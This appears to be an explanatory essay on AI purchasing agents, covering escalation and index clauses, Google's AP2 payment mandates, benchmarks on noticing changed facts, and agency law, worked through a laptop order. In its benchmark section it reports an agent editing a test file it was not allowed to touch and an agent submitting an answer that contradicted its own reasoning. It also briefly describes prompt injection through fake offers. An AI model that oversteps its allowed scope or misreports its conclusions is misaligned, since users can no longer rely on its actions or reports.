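American house buyers sometimes use an escalation clause, which ties their price to other buyers' offers instead of an index. A buyer might offer $400,000 and promise to beat any rival offer by an increment of $3,000, up to a cap of $430,000. If the best rival offer is $412,000, the clause raises the buyer's price to $415,000.

The seller usually has to prove the rise by showing the buyer a copy of the rival offer. This proof matters much more than proof of an index figure would, because the seller holds the evidence and gains if the rival offer is high. The clause should also define how to compare offers. If a rival offers $412,000 but wants the seller to pay $8,000 of the closing costs, the offer is worth $404,000 to the seller. A clause that compares only prices would therefore cost the buyer $8,000 more than one that compares what the seller would keep.

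The buyer's main problem is that the seller can see the cap. The seller doesn't have to accept the offer as written and can instead ask for $430,000, which the buyer has just revealed they are willing to pay. If the buyer agrees, disclosing the cap has cost them $15,000 compared with the $415,000 the clause would have produced. They may still prefer the clause if they would otherwise have lost the house to a rival while they were asleep or at work.

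An AI agent could make the same mistake by telling the laptop supplier that it will match any other customer's price up to $1,125. A cap that the other side will see is much safer when that side can't control the trigger. The cap in the March agreement does less damage because the supplier can raise the price towards $1,100 only if the index supports it.

### Formula or procedure

A formula covers the changes the parties anticipated. For other changes, they can agree on a procedure, such as a duty to negotiate or a right for one side to order changes. Economists have studied which of these approaches firms choose in industries with long-term contracts.

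*Price Adjustment in Long-Term Contracts* (Joskow, 1988) examined agreements between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. A power station next to a mine can't easily buy coal elsewhere, and the mine may have no other large customer, so both want a long commitment. But a price fixed for decades would eventually become so high or low that one of them would want to leave the contract. Most of the agreements set a base price and adjusted it for changes in the costs of inputs such as labour and materials.

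In *The Performance of Long-Term Contracts* (1990), Joskow found that when the market value of coal fell in the 1980s, prices under existing agreements were slow to fall. A formula based on the cost of mining coal doesn't lower the price when other mines start selling coal for less. The laptop clause has the same limitation. If the supplier's rivals cut their prices to $900 to clear unsold stock, the component index may not change, and the firm will still owe $1,000.

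Crocker and Masten (1991), in *Pretia ex Machina?*, studied contracts between natural gas producers and pipelines, some of which adjusted prices by formula while others provided for renegotiation. A formula is easy to apply but can miss the right price badly. When the parties renegotiate, they can use everything they know by then, but each side spends time and money trying to get a larger share. Crocker and Masten found that longer contracts and greater uncertainty favoured renegotiation, which fits this tradeoff, since a formula then has more time and more ways to go wrong.

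Building contracts need a procedure for changes because the work itself may change, as well as its price. Chakravarty and MacLeod (2009), in *Contracting in the Shadow of the Law*, analysed the American Institute of Architects' standard forms. If the owner wants to move a window halfway through the job, the two sides can sign a change order that sets a new price. If they can't agree on one, the owner can order the change anyway, and the builder must do the work while the architect sets a price based on reasonable costs. The forms settle who decides and how the builder gets paid without listing the possible changes. Chakravarty and MacLeod argue that such rules are an efficient response to the remedies that courts offer.

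All this evidence comes from large, expensive contracts. The firms also chose their own terms, so the studies can't show how the same firms would have fared under different ones. The pattern is still a reasonable guide for the laptops. The firm can name and measure the risk from component prices, so a formula suits it. A discontinued model or a supplier in financial trouble is better left to a procedure, such as asking the user. AI agents might make haggling easier, which would make procedures the better choice more often, but none of these studies tests that.

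### Payment mandates for AI agents

A price-adjustment clause binds a buyer and a seller who have both read it. But when an agent pays by card, the shop and the card company haven't seen the user's instruction, so they can't tell whether the agent is following it. They need a mandate, a recorded authorisation that states what the agent may do, within what limits and until when. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for such mandates.

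Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The roadmap for its first version listed support for purchases in which a person is present to approve the final cart. Version 0.2 added what Google calls "Human Not Present" payments, which an agent makes on instructions the user approved earlier. Google released this version as it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement of the donation to 28 April 2026 and reports that a FIDO working group will develop AP2 further.

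AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the authorisation into a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how much the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either mandate can be open, setting limits without specifying a particular purchase, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

To use AP2 for the laptops, the agent would draft both open mandates on Monday. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, would show them to the user, who might approve them with a fingerprint and then board a plane. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, a code that lets others verify the agent's signature, so nobody else can use them.

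On Wednesday the agent fills a cart, and the supplier sends back a signed checkout listing the items and the total. The agent signs closed mandates for this exact checkout. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's card details. If the purchase meets every limit, the credential provider releases a payment token. The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandates to the supplier, which runs its own checks before taking the money. The agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

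AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limits, which it calls constraints. Several of the laptop terms translate directly.

| Term of the order | AP2 constraint | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only from the named supplier | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | The supplier's name and website |
| Buy 40 of this model | Line items | The model's product ID, quantity 40 |
| Spend at most $45,000, including tax and delivery | Amount range | A maximum of 4,500,000 cents |
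| Pay by Friday evening | Execution date | Not after 6 p.m. on Friday |
| Use only the company card | Allowed payment instruments | That card |

For repeat orders, the user can also say how often the agent may use the mandate, how many times, and how much it may spend in total.

Like the March clause, these limits let a decision made on Monday govern a purchase on Wednesday. But the amount range is closer to a flat limit than to a formula. With a maximum of $45,000, the $43,200 order goes through whatever caused the increase. To hold the supplier to the formula, the user would have to set the maximum at $42,800. The credential provider should then refuse to release the money for an order at $1,080 per unit.

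Ordinary code must do all this checking, even at a company that otherwise runs on language models. AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. An agent that falls for a fake "today only" offer can still waste money, but only on the listed laptops, from the listed supplier, up to the limit.

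AP2 also partly avoids the house buyer's problem. The spending limit is in the Payment Mandate, which isn't meant for the merchant, and the supplier has to commit to a total before the agent presents any mandate. However, AP2 allows merchants to process their own payments. A supplier that did so could see the $45,000 limit after setting its price for this order, and could use it to price the next one.

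A mandate also needs an end date. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. The laptop mandate has to last from Monday to Friday, which leaves more time for something to change after the user signs.

### What a mandate cannot express

AP2 has no constraint that refers to an index, so the user can't sign the March formula and let the payment companies work out the price. Anyone may define a new constraint by giving it a name, a data format and a method of evaluation, but a company that doesn't recognise the constraint must treat it as failed. The company can then return an "unresolved constraint" error, and the agent can ask the user to approve the final purchase directly. Until most companies support an index constraint, purchases that include one will usually go back to the user for approval.

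Quantities are fixed too, because the line-items constraint requires exactly the stated number. A mandate for 40 laptops therefore doesn't cover the instruction to buy whatever is available if the supplier has 35 to 39. The agent also can't split one mandate across several checkouts, because AP2 doesn't yet have a safe way to prevent duplicate orders. If the supplier offers $1,040 per laptop for two separate orders of 20, the agent needs new mandates to accept.

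The standard constraints can't express some other terms. The execution date governs when the agent pays, not when the laptops arrive, so a payment on Thursday for delivery in three weeks would pass. Products match by ID alone, so the user can allow a particular newer model by listing its ID on Monday, but can't give general permission for newer models that run the firm's software. A refurbished laptop would also pass if the supplier sold it under the same ID as a new one.

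The documentation's own examples have this problem. One is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to encode, but someone has to turn "close" into a list of ticket IDs, and those IDs may not exist until the tickets go on sale. AP2 lets a merchant who is unsure about a request bring the user back to confirm it. This protects the user from bad seats, but the tickets may sell out before the user replies.

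A mandate also contains limits without the reasons for them. It can't show whether the user accepted the risk of paying $1,125 a laptop or copied $45,000 from a finance form. It also doesn't reflect later changes in what the user wants, such as when the hiring freeze cut the firm's need to 31 laptops. AP2 recommends that the agent give users a way to manage their active mandates and notify them of what it does, but a user who hears of the freeze on Tuesday still has to remember that a mandate for 40 laptops is active.

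### Common design faults

If the weights don't add up to 1, the price changes even when the index doesn't. With a fixed share of 0.3 and two weights of 0.4, for example, the laptops cost $1,100 on the day both sides sign. This fault is easy to catch by putting the base-date figures into the formula, which should return the original price.

Another mistake is to confuse index points with percentages. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an index rises from 129.9 to 136.0, which is 6.1 points but 4.7%. If the laptop clause had no threshold, the correct price after that rise would be about $1,033, but someone who read the 6.1 as a percentage would charge about $1,043. The error adds roughly $390 to the order and is hard to spot because both prices look plausible.

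A vague date can lead two honest people to different prices from the same publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How to Use the Producer Price Index* warns against wording such as an index "as of September 30", which could mean the figure for September or the latest figure available on that day, which would be for an earlier month. The Bureau also revises its figures for four months after releasing them and recommends using the final version. A buyer who needs laptops by Friday can't wait that long, so the clause should either use the latest final figure or set a provisional price and correct it later.

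Thresholds are often ambiguous as well. If the formula gives a 7% rise and the threshold is 5%, the supplier will claim the full 7%, for a price of $1,070. The buyer may reply that only the 2% above the threshold counts, for a price of $1,020. On 40 laptops, the difference is $2,000. The supplier's reading also makes the price jump at the threshold. An index rise of 7.1% leaves the price at $1,000, while a rise of 7.2% takes it to $1,050.40, so a supplier might hold back an order for a few days until the index has risen enough. If only the excess counts, the price rises smoothly and the supplier gains little by waiting.

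The wrong index can go unnoticed for years, until the formula price diverges from what the supplier pays or what competitors charge. In the contract behind *ALCOA v. Essex*, electricity costs rose faster than a general price index. White & Case warns that a consumer index will probably misstate construction costs, and that an index for a raw material leaves out the cost of manufacturing and transport. Before signing, the firm can run the laptop formula on the past five years of index figures and compare the results with what it paid.

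Disputes over individual invoices tend to expose vague cost terms. White & Case cites English decisions that a "wage" in such a clause didn't include holiday pay, and Australian ones that an "average weekly wage" could include sick leave. A related fault lets the supplier recover the same cost twice, for instance by charging $1,070 under the formula and adding a $30 "component surcharge" under another clause. If a formula is too muddled to apply, a court may leave the price unchanged, substitute a reasonable price or find the whole contract void.

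The clause can also conflict with the payment limit. If the $1,070 excludes a 6% sales tax, the order comes to $45,368, and the credential provider will reject a payment that the supply agreement allows. Confusing cents with dollars can also set the wrong limit. AP2's documentation defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, while its example of a total budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. Someone who enters 45000 as the maximum for the laptops has set a limit of $450 and will find out when the payment fails. Someone who makes the opposite mistake and enters the total budget in cents, as 4,500,000, allows the agent to spend up to $4.5 million over repeated orders, and no error message will reveal the mistake.

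## Noticing that a relevant fact has changed

A rule such as "up to $1,100 each, go ahead" works only if the agent knows the current price when it orders. An agent that noted $1,000 on Monday and never checked again would apply the rule to an outdated price. It would also miss a change that no rule mentions, such as the hiring freeze on Tuesday.

### A procedure for rechecking

The agent can begin by listing the facts that the instruction depends on, many of which are unstated. For example, "Buy 40 laptops" depends on 40 people needing one, the firm still having the money, and the supplier being able to deliver by Friday. A fact belongs on the list only if a change in it would change what the agent does. The friend buying the train ticket to the coast doesn't need to watch the forecast, because they would buy the ticket whatever the weather.

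Next, the agent identifies which facts could change before it acts, and how it would find out. A particular model's screen size will be the same on Thursday as on Monday, so the agent only needs to check it once. The supplier can change the price or run out of stock at any hour. The number of new employees changes less often, but the supplier's website won't show it.

The agent should check everything on the list once at the start, because some of it may already be wrong. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars, found 93 mentions of places that had permanently closed, about 0.7% of all valid mentions. Only one name, mentioned 10 times, was probably invented. Asking the AI system whether it was sure a place existed would not have helped much with the closed places, because they had once existed.

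The agent then decides when to check each fact again, either at a set time or after an event. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated ten-day purchase of a computer monitor in which the agent does both. It schedules a stock check for Tuesday morning, and later looks for a price adjustment after a notification that the product listing has changed. Waiting for notifications takes little work, but the absence of one can mean either that nothing has changed or that the alert is broken, so an agent that relies on them should still check for itself occasionally.

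The agent should make its last check just before any step that is hard to undo, such as placing an order or turning down another supplier's offer that won't be available tomorrow. It doesn't need to check before filling an online cart, because it can empty the cart again.

Reading new messages from the user and the supplier before placing the order takes little effort and can reveal some events that nobody thought to list.

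### The gap between checking and acting

Even if an agent checks a fact carefully, the fact can change before the agent acts on it. Computer security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. For example, a program may confirm that a user is allowed to open a file, but someone may swap the file for another before the program opens it.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes a task in which an agent has to book a hotel suite while an advertisement drifts around the screen and blocks the page. The agent takes a screenshot, works out where the Close button is, and clicks there, but the advertisement has already moved and the click misses. Reasoning more carefully about the screenshot would only lengthen the delay.

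With the laptops, the gap is usually longer and the facts change more slowly. If the price has a 2% chance of changing on any day, a reading from two days ago has about a 4% chance of being out of date, while one from ten minutes ago has about a 1 in 7,000 chance. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking again on the day of purchase. Shortening the gap by a few more minutes matters only for facts that change very quickly, such as the stock of a model in high demand.

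When the supplier controls the facts, the agent can sometimes eliminate the risk of ordering based on outdated information. It can ask the supplier to hold the price and reserve 40 machines until 5 p.m., so that those two facts don't change while it checks the others. Or it can put the condition in the order itself: "40 laptops at no more than $1,080 each, all in stock, otherwise no order." A signed checkout under Google's payment protocol does something similar for the price.

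Neither method works for facts about the user's firm. No supplier can guarantee that the firm still needs 40 laptops, so the agent has to check that as late as it reasonably can.

### How well AI agents notice changes

Tests from 2026 suggest that agents often skip these checks, and that they sometimes find a change and then fail to act on it.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding agents on software repairs in which something changes partway through. The agent works up to a set point, where the researchers save its files and full history. They then continue the run twice from that point, once with nothing changed and once with a change, such as a colleague's edit to the code or a revised goal from the user. Because the two continuations share a past, a failure in only the changed one is easier to attribute to the change, although randomness in the model still accounts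 for some of the differences. The researchers used 120 scenarios and introduced each change at nine different points.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best results, but its success rate fell from 67.35% in the unchanged runs to 24.79% in the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, fell from 62.01% to 18.33%, and the other 15 systems also did worse after a change.

A run succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to it. In one case, a reviewer asked for a software library to appear at a particular place in a list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the request and put the library in the right place, but the run failed because it also edited a test file that it wasn't supposed to touch. Changed runs also face checks that unchanged runs don't, including whether the agent looked at the current state after the change and before its first edit, so some of the drop comes from these extra checks.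 The 24.79% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra noticed a change. It may have done so considerably more often.

In ten of the scenarios, the agent's evidence, such as a test result, describes an earlier state, and the agent must get current evidence before acting. All 17 systems scored zero on these. But a scenario counts only if the agent succeeds both with and without the change, so a zero doesn't prove that stale evidence caused the failures. Huang and colleagues describe two of these scenarios in detail, both with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in both the agent also failed the run without the change. One of them still clearly shows the agent failing to use current evidence. It switched from an outdated source back to the current one, then edited the code without reading anything from the current source.

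The researchers also tried helping five of the systems by telling the agent that something had changed, giving it a fresh reading of the current state, and removing the conversation from before the change. Together, these raised the combined score by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old conversation produced the largest gain in four of the five systems. A larger budget for reading and writing text helped at first, but beyond four million tokens (roughly, word fragments), quadrupling it added less than 0.3 points. An agent's own earlier reasoning may keep it following a plan that no longer fits. If so, an agent that finds a change should start again from the instruction and the current facts, and carry over only the work that is still valid.

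Buying laptops is more like the tasks in *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models. The agents plan dinners, trips and meetings in six simulated cities built from real map data, where restaurants close and traffic builds up as a simulated clock runs. On 149 tasks, the models succeeded 19.1% of the time on average when nothing changed. Success fell to 5.7% when relevant facts changed (a relative drop of 70.3%), and to 4.0% when unrelated things changed too (a relative drop of 79.3%). The relative drops are so large partly because the models did badly even when nothing changed. In absolute terms, success fell by 13 to 15 percentage points.

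In one of these tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to arrange a dinner for eight. At 11:14 it looked up a restaurant called The Buttery, which suited the group, and submitted it as a provisional plan without booking it. It then moved the clock forward to 12:30. Meanwhile, The Buttery had closed for a private function at 11:22, and at 11:38 one guest had dropped her request for vegetarian food, which made a different restaurant the right choice. The agent confirmed the plan without looking anything up, although it still had 15 minutes before the deadline and a single query about The Buttery would have revealed the closure.

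This pattern was common. Depending on the model, agents made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. They queried the affected fact again in only about a fifth of the runs that reached a relevant change. Asking more questions in general didn't help much, because noticing a change depended on going back to the particular fact that had changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash made three times as many queries as GPT-5.6 Sol, but even the runs with the most queries discovered fewer than 30% of the relevant changes on average.

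Zhou and colleagues also separated failing to find a change from failing to use it. They tested three of the models in a version of the tasks where the agent received every relevant update without having to search. The average success rate was 21.9% with no changes, 16.3% when the agent received the updates, and 7.2% when it had to find them. So in these tasks about 60% of the loss came from having to discover the changes, and the rest from handling them badly.

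The second kind of failure occurred in another task, where Claude Opus 5 had to decide whether someone could make a trip within 56 minutes. It found a traffic alert, added the delay, got a total of 62 minutes, and explained that the trip would take too long, but then submitted an answer that marked the trip as feasible. An agent could make the same mistake with the laptops by writing "the firm now needs 31" in its notes and leaving 40 in the cart. Comparing each field of the final order with the latest facts would catch this.

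One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* is similar to the laptop order. An accountant asks the agent to fill in a month's purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, more messages arrive. One makes an exception for a camera that the marketing team wants. A later one raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. The agent gets a notification, so it doesn't have to guess when to look, but it must read the message and then find which completed lines are now wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned about 45% of the available credit on tasks that change like this.

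Both models are now several versions old. In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of all 108 tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports partial-credit scores of 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents have clearly become better at long computer tasks, but only 10 of the 108 tasks change midway, so a model could improve this much without getting any better at noticing changes.

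Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests agents in a simulated environment where events continue while the agent thinks. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 42.1% overall, 40.4% on tasks that require adapting to changes, and 0.0% on tasks that depend on timing. *GAIA2*, a set of slides by the benchmark's developers for a 2026 conference, still lists 42% as the best result and adds that models which reason at length do well without a deadline. GPT-5 therefore probably scored zero on the timing tasks more because it was slow than because it misunderstood them. Meta submitted the GPT-5 result in September 2025, so it probably understates what current agents can do.

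*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models in any of these tests. It is a benchmark of agents that keep notes from one task to the next, and it tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 simulated applications that changed without announcement. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 24.84 out of 100 without notes and 73.97 with them. With notes, it scored only 39.10 on the first task after a change, but those tasks may also have been harder. After finishing that task, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.63% of the new information.

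A purchasing agent that orders laptops every few months would have old prices, contacts and delivery times in its notes. So it should store the date and source of each fact and use the notes mainly as a list of what to look up.

### How often to recheck

Researchers studied the timing of such checks long before language models. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran simulated agents on a grid where holes appeared and disappeared, and an agent scored points by filling them. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before considering a new one, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step. Reconsidering took time that an agent could have spent moving.

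Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner and took advantage of new holes. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered their plans only after particular events, such as their target hole disappearing. The equivalent for the laptops would be an alert that the supplier has run out of stock.

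Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge repeated the comparison in *Intention Reconsideration in Complex Environments* (2000), using worlds where an agent could see only part of the grid and its actions could fail. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), they let the agent decide as it went along whether to think again or take the next step, by estimating which was worth more.

By these standards, most of the agents in LiveGeo were bold, since they looked things up at the start and rarely did so again. An AI agent usually has little reason to check so rarely, because it can read a web page for a few cents, and a purchase that takes days leaves plenty of time for it. Checks are burdensome mainly when they interrupt a person.

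A simple model shows how the cost of a check should affect its timing. Suppose a fact changes λ times a day on average, each check costs c dollars, and the firm loses h dollars for each day that a change goes unnoticed. If the agent checks every T days, the checks cost c/T a day. A change will go unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so the expected loss from delay is λhT/2 a day. The total, c/T + λhT/2, is lowest when

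T = √(2c/(λh)).

In an invented example, a fact has a 2% chance of changing on each working day, and each day of delay in noticing the change costs $40. If the agent can check the fact for 10 cents, the best interval between checks is half a day. If it has to ask the user, and the interruption costs $2.50 of the user's time, the best interval is two and a half days. A check that costs 25 times as much should happen a fifth as often. Because the best interval depends on the square root of these figures, moderate errors in them don't change the schedule very much. A fact that changes four times as often as expected needs only twice as many checks.

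By the same arithmetic, the user has a reason to let the agent read the hiring plan. With access, the agent can check the number of new employees for 10 cents instead of $2.50, so it can afford to check twice a day.

The model treats every day of delay as equally harmful, which is often untrue. Suppose the supplier needs the order by noon on Thursday to deliver on Friday, and arranging another supplier takes a full day. An agent that discovers a shortage on Tuesday has time to switch suppliers, but one that discovers it at 11:55 on Thursday can only avoid placing a useless order, because it is too late to get the laptops elsewhere. The agent should therefore count back from the deadline and check the stock by noon on Wednesday, when it would still have time to switch.

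### A recheck schedule for the laptop order

The agent has asked the supplier for a quote on Monday, expects it on Wednesday, and has permission to read the firm's hiring plan and budget approvals. A reasonable schedule would be:

| Fact | Where the agent looks | While waiting for the quote | Just before ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs the firm's software | Manufacturer's specification | Once, on Monday | No recheck |
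| The firm has approved the money | Budget approvals | On Monday | First |
| 40 people need a laptop | Hiring plan | On Monday, then twice a day | Second |
| Nothing unexpected has happened | Messages from the user and supplier | Twice a day | Third |
| Delivery is possible by Friday | Supplier's website | On Monday, then twice a day | Fourth |
| 40 laptops are in stock | Supplier's website | On Monday, then twice a day | Fifth |
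| The total price is within the limit | Published price, then the quote | On Monday and when the quote arrives | Last, on the checkout page |

The sequence of the final checks matters because they take time. If the round lasts ten minutes, the first result is ten minutes old when the agent places the order, while the last is only seconds old. Stock is more likely than the budget to change in ten minutes, so the agent should check the budget first. If the user has to answer a question during the round and takes three hours, the agent should repeat the checks that come after the question.

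A few dozen lookups over the week cost a few dollars at 10 cents each. The agent can stop checking the price once it has ordered, unless the supplier offers refunds after price cuts. It should keep checking the delivery date until the laptops arrive.

On Wednesday at 10 a.m., the supplier has 52 laptops in stock and quotes $1,080 each, including tax and delivery, a price the agent may accept without asking. An agent that checked only the supplier's price and stock would order 40. On Monday, this agent had seen 40 new employees in the hiring plan, but its scheduled check on Tuesday evening failed because the file server was down. Just before ordering, it opens the plan again and finds that the firm froze hiring on Tuesday and now needs 31 laptops. The check cost 10 cents, and the nine extra laptops would have cost $9,720. The agent now has to work out whether an instruction to buy 40 laptops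 still authorizes it to buy any.

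## Whether the old instruction still gives authority

The user asked for 40 laptops, but under the current hiring plan the firm needs 31. The user hasn't withdrawn the instruction and may not have heard about the freeze. Courts have long dealt with the same problem in human agents, such as brokers and managers, whose instructions went out of date before they could carry them out. In law, an agent's authority depends on what the agent should understand the principal to want at the time of acting, which may differ from what the instruction says.

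### What the law asks of a human agent

The usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of court-made law that judges often follow but aren't bound by. Under it, an agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it done.

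Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, extends this authority to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Someone hired to drive a package across the country can therefore buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. The agent must interpret the instruction reasonably, and if the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. A buyer who knows that the boss always uses "about $1,000" to mean within $20 of that amount can't rely on a looser reading.

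The section also sets the time of interpretation as "when the agent determines how to act", so an agent that decides on Wednesday must read Monday's instruction in light of what it knows on Wednesday.

Authority can also end without a message from the principal. Under § 3.09, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of an agent told to buy silver just before the price doubles overnight. The agent may reasonably infer that its authority has ended or is suspended.

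Even an event much larger than a jump in the silver price may leave an agent's authority intact. Chest of Books' *Sec 2747 Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* quotes *Williams v. Paine*, a US Supreme Court case about a power of attorney that an army lieutenant and his wife signed in 1859. They wanted money for their share of some vacant land in Washington, and the taxes were a burden. The sale didn't happen until late 1864 or early 1865, during the Civil War, but the war gave them no obvious reason to keep the land. The Court held that war doesn't automatically revoke every agency, and that the result depends on the circumstances.

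Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work, unless doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else. This duty applies even when the agent's authority is clear. A human buyer who is authorized to pay $1,080 per laptop should still tell the boss the price if the boss would want to know. The boss can waive this duty by saying, "Just get them, I don't need the details."

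### Reading an instruction for its purpose

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its reporter. In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), she describes an agent as an extension of the principal. Unlike a trustee, who decides what is best for someone else, an agent tries to do what the principal would wish, and so must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes.

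Her 2014 chapter, *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*, gives two examples of why this can be difficult. In one, a manager has orders to buy no more horses, and then a horse dies. If the owner gave the order because the stable was full, the manager can probably replace the dead horse. If the owner was short of cash, the order was meant to prevent buying another one. The order is worded the same way in both cases, so the manager has to know the reason for it.

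In the other example, a patrol comes across an unguarded enemy general. The patrol has no orders about this because nobody expected it. The commander would presumably be glad to have him as a prisoner. But if the patrol's task was to stay hidden before an attack, capturing him could reveal the attack, and the commander may have other plans that the patrol doesn't know about. An unexpected opportunity can raise the same doubt about an instruction as an unexpected problem.

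DeMott considers agency a weak way to bind one's future self, because the principal stays in control throughout. The principal can send new instructions at any time and, under § 3.10 of the Restatement, can revoke the agent's authority even after promising not to. Even without a new message, the agent has to read the old instruction in light of what the principal wants now.

Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas to be released. Under ordinary agency rules, those pleas would revoke his earlier order, unless the song had deprived him of legal capacity. To bind himself securely, he would need to give someone else a right of their own. The law allows this in a few cases. For example, a borrower can give a lender a power to sell pledged goods that the borrower can't later revoke, because the power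 exists to protect the lender.

The principal's earlier consent still has force towards outsiders. DeMott writes that consent given in advance continues to "lurk" and can bind principals to a transaction they would now prefer to avoid. If a human buyer orders laptops on Wednesday within the authority the firm gave on Monday, the firm can't escape the contract by telling the supplier it has changed its mind.

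### When the user wants the earlier plan kept

An agent that always follows the user's present wishes would defeat the point of some instructions. Suppose a user knows they get carried away at auctions, so they tell an agent in advance to bid no more than $600 for a used server. A rival bids $620, and the user, who is watching, would now happily pay $640. If the agent bids higher, the limit fails to protect the user as they intended. A monthly spending limit is likewise useless if the agent lifts it whenever the user wants to spend more.

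Besides guarding against temptation, keeping to an earlier plan can get a firm better terms. Suppose laptops are scarce, and the supplier reserves stock only for customers who reliably buy at its posted price. On Wednesday that price is equally likely to be $960 or $1,080. Another supplier always charges $1,050. A firm that buys from the first supplier at either price pays $1,020 on average. A firm known to switch whenever the price is $1,080 gets no reserved stock and always pays $1,050. On Monday, the better plan is therefore to buy at either price. But if the price turns out to be $1,080, the firm could save $1,200 on 40 laptops by abandoning the plan.

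In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished three ways of handling such a choice. A myopic buyer promises on Monday to buy at either price, then switches on Wednesday. A sophisticated buyer foresees the switch, makes no promise and pays $1,050. A resolute buyer makes the promise and keeps it because the plan as a whole was the best available. McClennen defended resolute choice partly by arguing that resolute people do better by their own standards.

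Critics reply that by Wednesday the reservation has served its purpose, so only the consequences from then on should count. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) illustrates this objection. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before you are due to drink, and you keep it whether or not you do. Once you have the money, drinking seems pointless, and if you know that in advance, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

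Michael Bratman takes an intermediate position in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998). He asks how people would feel afterwards about having kept to the plan. Someone who resists a second bottle of wine is usually glad the next day, so it can be rational to resist, whereas someone who drinks the toxin only regrets it. The bidder is like the person who resists the wine, because the bidder will probably be glad on Thursday that the agent stopped at $600. The laptop buyer is harder to classify, because being reliable benefits a firm that orders every few months but not one that will never buy again.

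This dispute concerns events that the planner foresaw. The resolute buyer knew on Monday that the price might be $1,080 and decided what to do if it was. If the supplier had gone bankrupt instead, the plan would have contained no decision for the buyer to stick to. Richard Holton defends resolutions in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) and draws a similar distinction. He thinks it is unreasonable to reconsider a resolution because of the temptation it was meant to overcome, but reasonable to do so when changed circumstances defeat its purpose.

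### A test for accepted risks and gaps

The debate suggests a test for whether an event is a risk the user accepted or a gap in the instruction. The agent should consider whether the user, when giving the instruction, had in mind an event of this kind and rough size, and meant the instruction to hold if it happened. If so, the agent still has authority, even if the user would now prefer a different instruction. If not, the agent has to consider whether the user would still agree to the instruction after learning of the event.

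This test is compatible with § 3.09, although that section refers to what the principal would assent to now. If a user gave an instruction knowing that an event might happen, the instruction is good evidence of what they want if it does. The agent needs more than the event to conclude that the user has changed their mind. A clear message from the user is enough, because the user can still revoke the instruction.

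The agent can't know what the user is thinking on Monday, so it has to rely on evidence. The instruction may include a range or a reason. The user may have received something in return for taking the risk, like the woman who paid half price for a non-refundable ticket. Past orders are also evidence, since a user who paid 8% more than expected in March without complaint is likely to tolerate it again.

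The size of the change matters because people accept risks within limits. Someone who says "prices are jumping around, just get them" has probably accepted a rise of 8%, but probably not a doubling, even if they forgot to set a maximum price.

The $1,080 quote comes out differently depending on what the agent knows about Monday:

| What the agent knows | Classification | Authority to pay $1,080 |
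|---|---|---|
| The user wrote "up to $1,100 each, all in, go ahead" | The instruction provides for it | Continues |
| The user promised to buy at Wednesday's price in return for reserved stock | Accepted risk | Continues |
| The user wrote "about $1,000" and set a $45,000 ceiling, without giving reasons | Unclear | Probably continues |
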